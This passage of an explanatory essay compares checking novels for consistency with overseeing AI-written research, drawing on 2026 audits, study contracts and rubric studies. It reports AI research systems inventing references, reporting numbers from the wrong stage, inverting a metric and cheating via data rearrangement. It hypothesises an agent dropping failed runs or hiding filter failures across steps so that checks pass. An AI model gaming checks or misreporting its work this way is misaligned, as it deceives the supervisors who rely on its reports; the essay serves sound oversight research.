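To test whether good summaries of a book's parts led to a good summary of the whole book, the researchers had two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. On a scale of 1 to 7, these readers gave more than 5 percent of the best model's summaries a 6 and more than 15 percent a 5. But on average, they rated the model's summaries well below human-written ones. The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because mistakes carried over from each stage to the next.

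Many of the summaries read like lists of events. Wu and colleagues think that decomposition may be partly the cause. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A clue in a mystery can seem too minor to keep until the last chapter explains it. A slow change of feeling can disappear if no single chapter contains enough of it to mention. If Nora's growing trust in Edwin shows only in where she sits at dinner, every chapter summary may leave it out, and someone working only from the summaries can't recover it.

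Newer models can read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need the text cut up, but their supervisors still have limited time. Several 2026 proposals for supervising AI-written research divide the work differently, by checking one claim at a time against its evidence.

### Which parts of a paper resemble continuity?

Suppose an AI agent builds a filter to block harmful requests to a chatbot, then writes a paper about it. According to the abstract, the filter blocked 95 percent of 1,000 harmful requests. Some questions about this paper closely resemble questions about *The Ferry House*.

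| In the novel | In the filter paper | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's age in chapters 1 and 12 | The figure of 95 percent in the abstract and in the results | Two passages |
| A real place that a character mentions | An earlier study that the paper cites | An outside source |
| What Edwin could know by chapter 20 | A conclusion about languages in which the agent may not have tested the filter | A record of everything that happened before |
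| A promised confession that never comes | A planned test that the paper never mentions | The plan |
| Whether the confession is moving | Whether the question matters and the test could answer it | Judgment |

Citations, numbers and descriptions of methods are most like continuity, because a checker can compare each of them with something specific. The importance of the question is more like a novel's overall quality. The soundness of the design falls in between. A checker can point out that the agent built and tested its filter on the same requests, but has to understand why that makes the 95 percent figure meaningless for new requests.

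Contradictions are easier to judge in a paper than in a novel. A novelist may contradict herself on purpose, and a character may lie about her age. Researchers have no comparable reason to report two different values for the same measurement.

### Tracing each claim to its evidence

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every claim in a paper should lead back to a source through a recorded chain of evidence. A citation should lead to a real publication that supports the statement, and a number should lead to a recorded output such as an experiment log. A description of a method should match the code. A conclusion should follow from other supported claims.

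The researchers, who work at Google, built ScientistOne, a system that keeps such records while it does research and writes papers. They compared it with four other systems, each of which wrote 15 papers on five problems in computer systems. Their audit reran the code, looked for code that broke the task's rules, searched databases for every reference, and had language models compare each method section with the code. A language model acting as a reviewer then scored the papers from 1 to 10.

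| System | Score reproduced | Code broke task rules | Invented references | Method matched code | Average review | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 | 4.5 | 6 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 | 3.4 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 | 2.5 | 1 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 | 2.5 | 0 of 15 |
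| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 | 1.9 | 0 of 15 |

Some of the failures would have misled a reader badly. One DeepScientist paper treated a metric where lower is better as a score to maximize, which made the worst result look like the best. AI Scientist-v2 sometimes reported the best number from a different stage of the experiment, such as 25.39 when the submitted code scored 22.79. AutoResearchClaw wrote its papers without access to the logic of its code, and described algorithms that the code did not contain.

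The comparison favors ScientistOne in some ways, because the same team designed the system and the audit, and had to adapt the rivals to tasks they were not built for. For this reason, the team advises against comparing AI Scientist-v2 on task rules and method descriptions. People confirmed every failure that the first three checks reported, and a sample of the judgments about methods. This is good evidence that the failures the audit reports are real, but weak evidence that it finds most failures. For example, one DeepScientist paper used code that rearranged the data it was supposed to organize, which was cheating, but only two of five judges noticed, too few for the audit to count it.

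The audit also leaves out conclusions. Meng and colleagues write that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five tasks, but in their results table, AI-Researcher's best solution to a problem about cutting network costs scores 734, against 626 for the human experts, where lower is better. This contradiction is the research equivalent of Nora's age, and none of the four checks would catch it.

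ScientistOne's papers passed nearly every check, yet the automated reviewer rejected nine of the 15. It gave them an average of 2.3 out of 4 for soundness, and three papers on the same problem received overall scores of 1, 3 and 8. Its most frequent complaints about the five systems' papers were that they did not compare their methods with published ones and measured a substitute for performance instead of testing a complete system. An author can correct every reference and number without fixing either fault. The automated reviewer may be wrong about particular papers, and the systems differ in too many ways to show how much the evidence records improved the reviews.

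Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that as papers become easier to write, the hard part is tracing their claims. They propose four measures: how many claims have a link to evidence, whether that evidence supports them, whether the paper discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort an audit takes. Measuring effort discourages a system from citing a long book for every sentence, which would count as a link but leave the auditor to find the relevant page.

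A system could also store its claims outside the paper. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving each claim its own record, with links to the evidence and to the result of every check. If someone discovers a fault in an experiment, an auditor can look up all the claims that relied on it. Yin and colleagues stress that a claim record is "not a guarantee of truth". As with NSTAgent's story state, a system that writes both the paper and the records can make the same mistake in both.

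### When the paper is consistent but the study is not sound

Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which The AI Scientist, an early research system, tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its new method raised accuracy but also required more computation. The system still presented the result as more efficient training, with accuracy as the main evidence. A reviewer who compared the paper's methods with its results could find them consistent, because the contradiction was with the original goal. Automated reviewers often work from the same material as the automated writer, so they can repeat its error.

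Waks and Glocker (2026) argue in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* that two studies can produce identical files and still deserve different verdicts. Suppose the agent in the filter example planned 24 test runs, dropped the four worst, citing "technical problems", and reported the average of the other 20. An honest agent that had planned only 20 runs could submit the same paper, code and data. A reviewer who sees only those files has to treat the two agents alike.

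Their solution is a study contract, which people approve before the work begins. It fixes the question, data, comparisons, measures and expected runs, and the changes the agent may make on its own. A checker then compares what the agent did with what people approved. Under the contract, the agent would have to account for all 24 runs, including the four that failed.

Waks and Glocker planted one fault in each of eight sets of study files and showed them to 18 language-model judges. Six of the faults left a contradiction in the files, such as unequal budgets for two methods under comparison. The judges flagged these in 101 of 108 cases. The other two faults were omissions, which the judges flagged in only 3 of 36 cases. They mostly declined to give a verdict on the omissions, as their instructions allowed, and never declared a faulty set of files clean.

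A simple program that had the approved plans caught all eight faults. It also had a rule written for each fault, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from the plans. The researchers wrote all the examples themselves, and nobody has peer-reviewed the work. Still, the pattern fits the difficulty checkers have with abandoned plotlines in fiction.

A contract doesn't correct flaws in the plan it is based on. For example, if supervisors approve a plan to test the filter on the same requests used to build it, the agent can follow the plan exactly and still get a worthless result.

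### Acceptance is not truth

Peer reviewers judge papers as wholes, so their decisions can help measure how much written criteria leave out. Spangher and colleagues compared such criteria with a model trained directly on people's verdicts and found some of the largest gaps between the two in academic papers. Programs and written criteria together captured 64 percent of the predictable signal for prizes, 61 percent for acceptance by reviewers, and 58 percent for citation counts.

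The "predictable signal" is how far the full model's AUC rises above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. For example, if the full model reaches 0.75 and the criteria reach 0.65, the criteria capture 0.15 of the 0.25 signal, or 60 percent. The figures therefore don't mean that written criteria predicted 61 percent of acceptance decisions correctly.

The difference affected which papers the models chose. When the two models picked different papers from the same group, the full model picked the highly cited paper 4.4 times as often as the criteria model did, and the accepted paper 2.1 times as often.

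The two-fifths that written checks miss may not all be part of what makes research good. Reviewers sometimes accept false papers and reject true ones, and a wrong result can attract many citations. The model trained on reviewers' verdicts may therefore score papers higher for fashionable topics or surprising claims. Across the fields in the study, people who examined texts with large gaps most often noticed clear writing, novelty and a twist of some kind, none of which makes a finding true. The verdicts also don't reflect a single notion of quality, since the criteria that predicted citations agreed only weakly with those that predicted prizes (a rank correlation of 0.47).

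Written criteria that predict acceptance poorly may therefore still detect errors well. In mathematics, checks of correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted on a question-and-answer site, but a false step found by a proof checker is an error whether or not people accept the proof. To learn how many errors written criteria miss, researchers would need to test them on papers with known errors, such as planted faults or results that failed to replicate, and compare them with experts who read each paper in full.

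Spangher and colleagues recommend relying on rubrics where the gap is small and leaving some judgments to people where models can't learn them. This is sensible advice for deciding which questions are interesting, but a poor guide to where automated error checks are safe, because the study did not measure errors.

### One method for papers and stories

Researchers have tried the same training method on both research papers and fiction. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), who did not develop ConStory-Checker or ConWriter, removed one section from published papers, had leading models write a replacement, and asked other models which version was better. The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons. The machine-written version scored higher every time on rubrics that GPT-5.6 designed for the task.

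The team then had a language model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics, so that the rubrics would score the human sections higher. The revision used only 52 sections from 13 papers. The early rubrics had listed everything in the paper and given a section credit for covering it all, which turned each section into a small version of the whole paper. The revised rubrics gave credit for including only what belonged in the section.

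The researchers used these rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, and used the same approach to train a version that continued stories by published authors. In blind comparisons with the original model, they preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on stories. They call these checks small and preliminary. They were also judging a system they had built, and they did not compare it with the human authors or a leading model.

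The method assumes that the human version is better, so a rubric could also earn a high score by rewarding human quirks unrelated to quality. For papers, the model received the rest of a human-written paper and only had to fill in the missing section, so it could write an excellent conclusion to a study with a fatal flaw. The results suggest that learned rubrics can improve how research reads, but they don't test whether rubrics can distinguish good research from bad.

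Another part of *Aligning Autoresearch* is more relevant to choosing research questions. The team asked an AI agent to create tests for other research agents. Without human direction, it produced a test that was too easy to be very informative, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98 out of 100. When a person specified the topic in one sentence, Claude scored 83 on one test and 91 on another. With detailed instructions and a selection of sources, the scores fell to 66 and 84. Lower scores don't necessarily mean a better test, though automated judges also checked that the tests were valid. The undirected result comes from a single run on a topic the agent chose itself, so this is weak evidence that people still add the most when they decide what to study and how.

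### Where research differs from a novel

All of a novel's internal contradictions are in its text, because Nora in *The Ferry House* has no age outside the book to check against. A research paper describes a world that exists outside it, so passing a consistency check proves less about a paper than about a novel. The filter paper could be consistent with itself, its code and its logs, and still be wrong about how the filter handles future requests.

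Research, unlike fiction, can also be checked by repeating the work. Rerunning the code, as Meng and colleagues did, shows only that the same program gives the same score. Testing the filter on 1,000 new requests would show whether the claim is true. A supervisor who can run that test doesn't need to agree with anyone about the quality of the paper. But some studies take years or cost millions to repeat, and these are often the ones where a mistake matters most.

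Another difference is that a novelist has no reason to hide a wrong date from her copy editor, whereas an AI system trained to pass checks may learn to produce work that passes whether or not it is sound. It can also spread a flaw across pieces so that each piece looks reasonable. In the filter study, one step might remove requests over 500 words as "malformed", which looks like ordinary cleaning. Another might build a filter that fails on long requests, and a third might calculate the success rate on the requests that remain. Three people who each check one step may find nothing wrong, even though the steps together produce a success rate that leaves out the cases in which the filter fails.

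Adding more people who each read one piece won't help much with this. A better approach is to have someone follow one thing through the entire study, such as what happened to every request between collection and the final table. This splits the work by property instead of by passage. Supervisors could also investigate a few randomly chosen studies in full, so no system could rely on people seeing only the pieces.

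### Which conclusions carry over?

Novels and research are most alike in that both can pass every available check without being good. In both cases, it also makes sense for the checker to build its own record from the original material. Models tend to miss errors in novel-length texts and probably also miss them in long experiment logs, but none of these studies measured that.

Checks deserve more weight in research than the weak link between consistency and readers' ratings of fiction would suggest. A publisher can reasonably ignore a mistake in Nora's age if readers don't care about it, but a wrong dose in a medical paper may harm a patient even if peer reviewers overlook it. A false central result should therefore be enough to reject a paper, instead of lowering its weighted score by a few points.

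Limited human attention is probably best used earlier in overseeing research than in editing a novel. An editor can wait for the finished manuscript, because everything a reader will judge is in it. A research supervisor who waits for the finished paper may have no way to learn which runs the agent left out or which question it began with. The supervisor's time is better spent on the question and the plan before the experiments start, and programs can compare the references, numbers and code afterwards.
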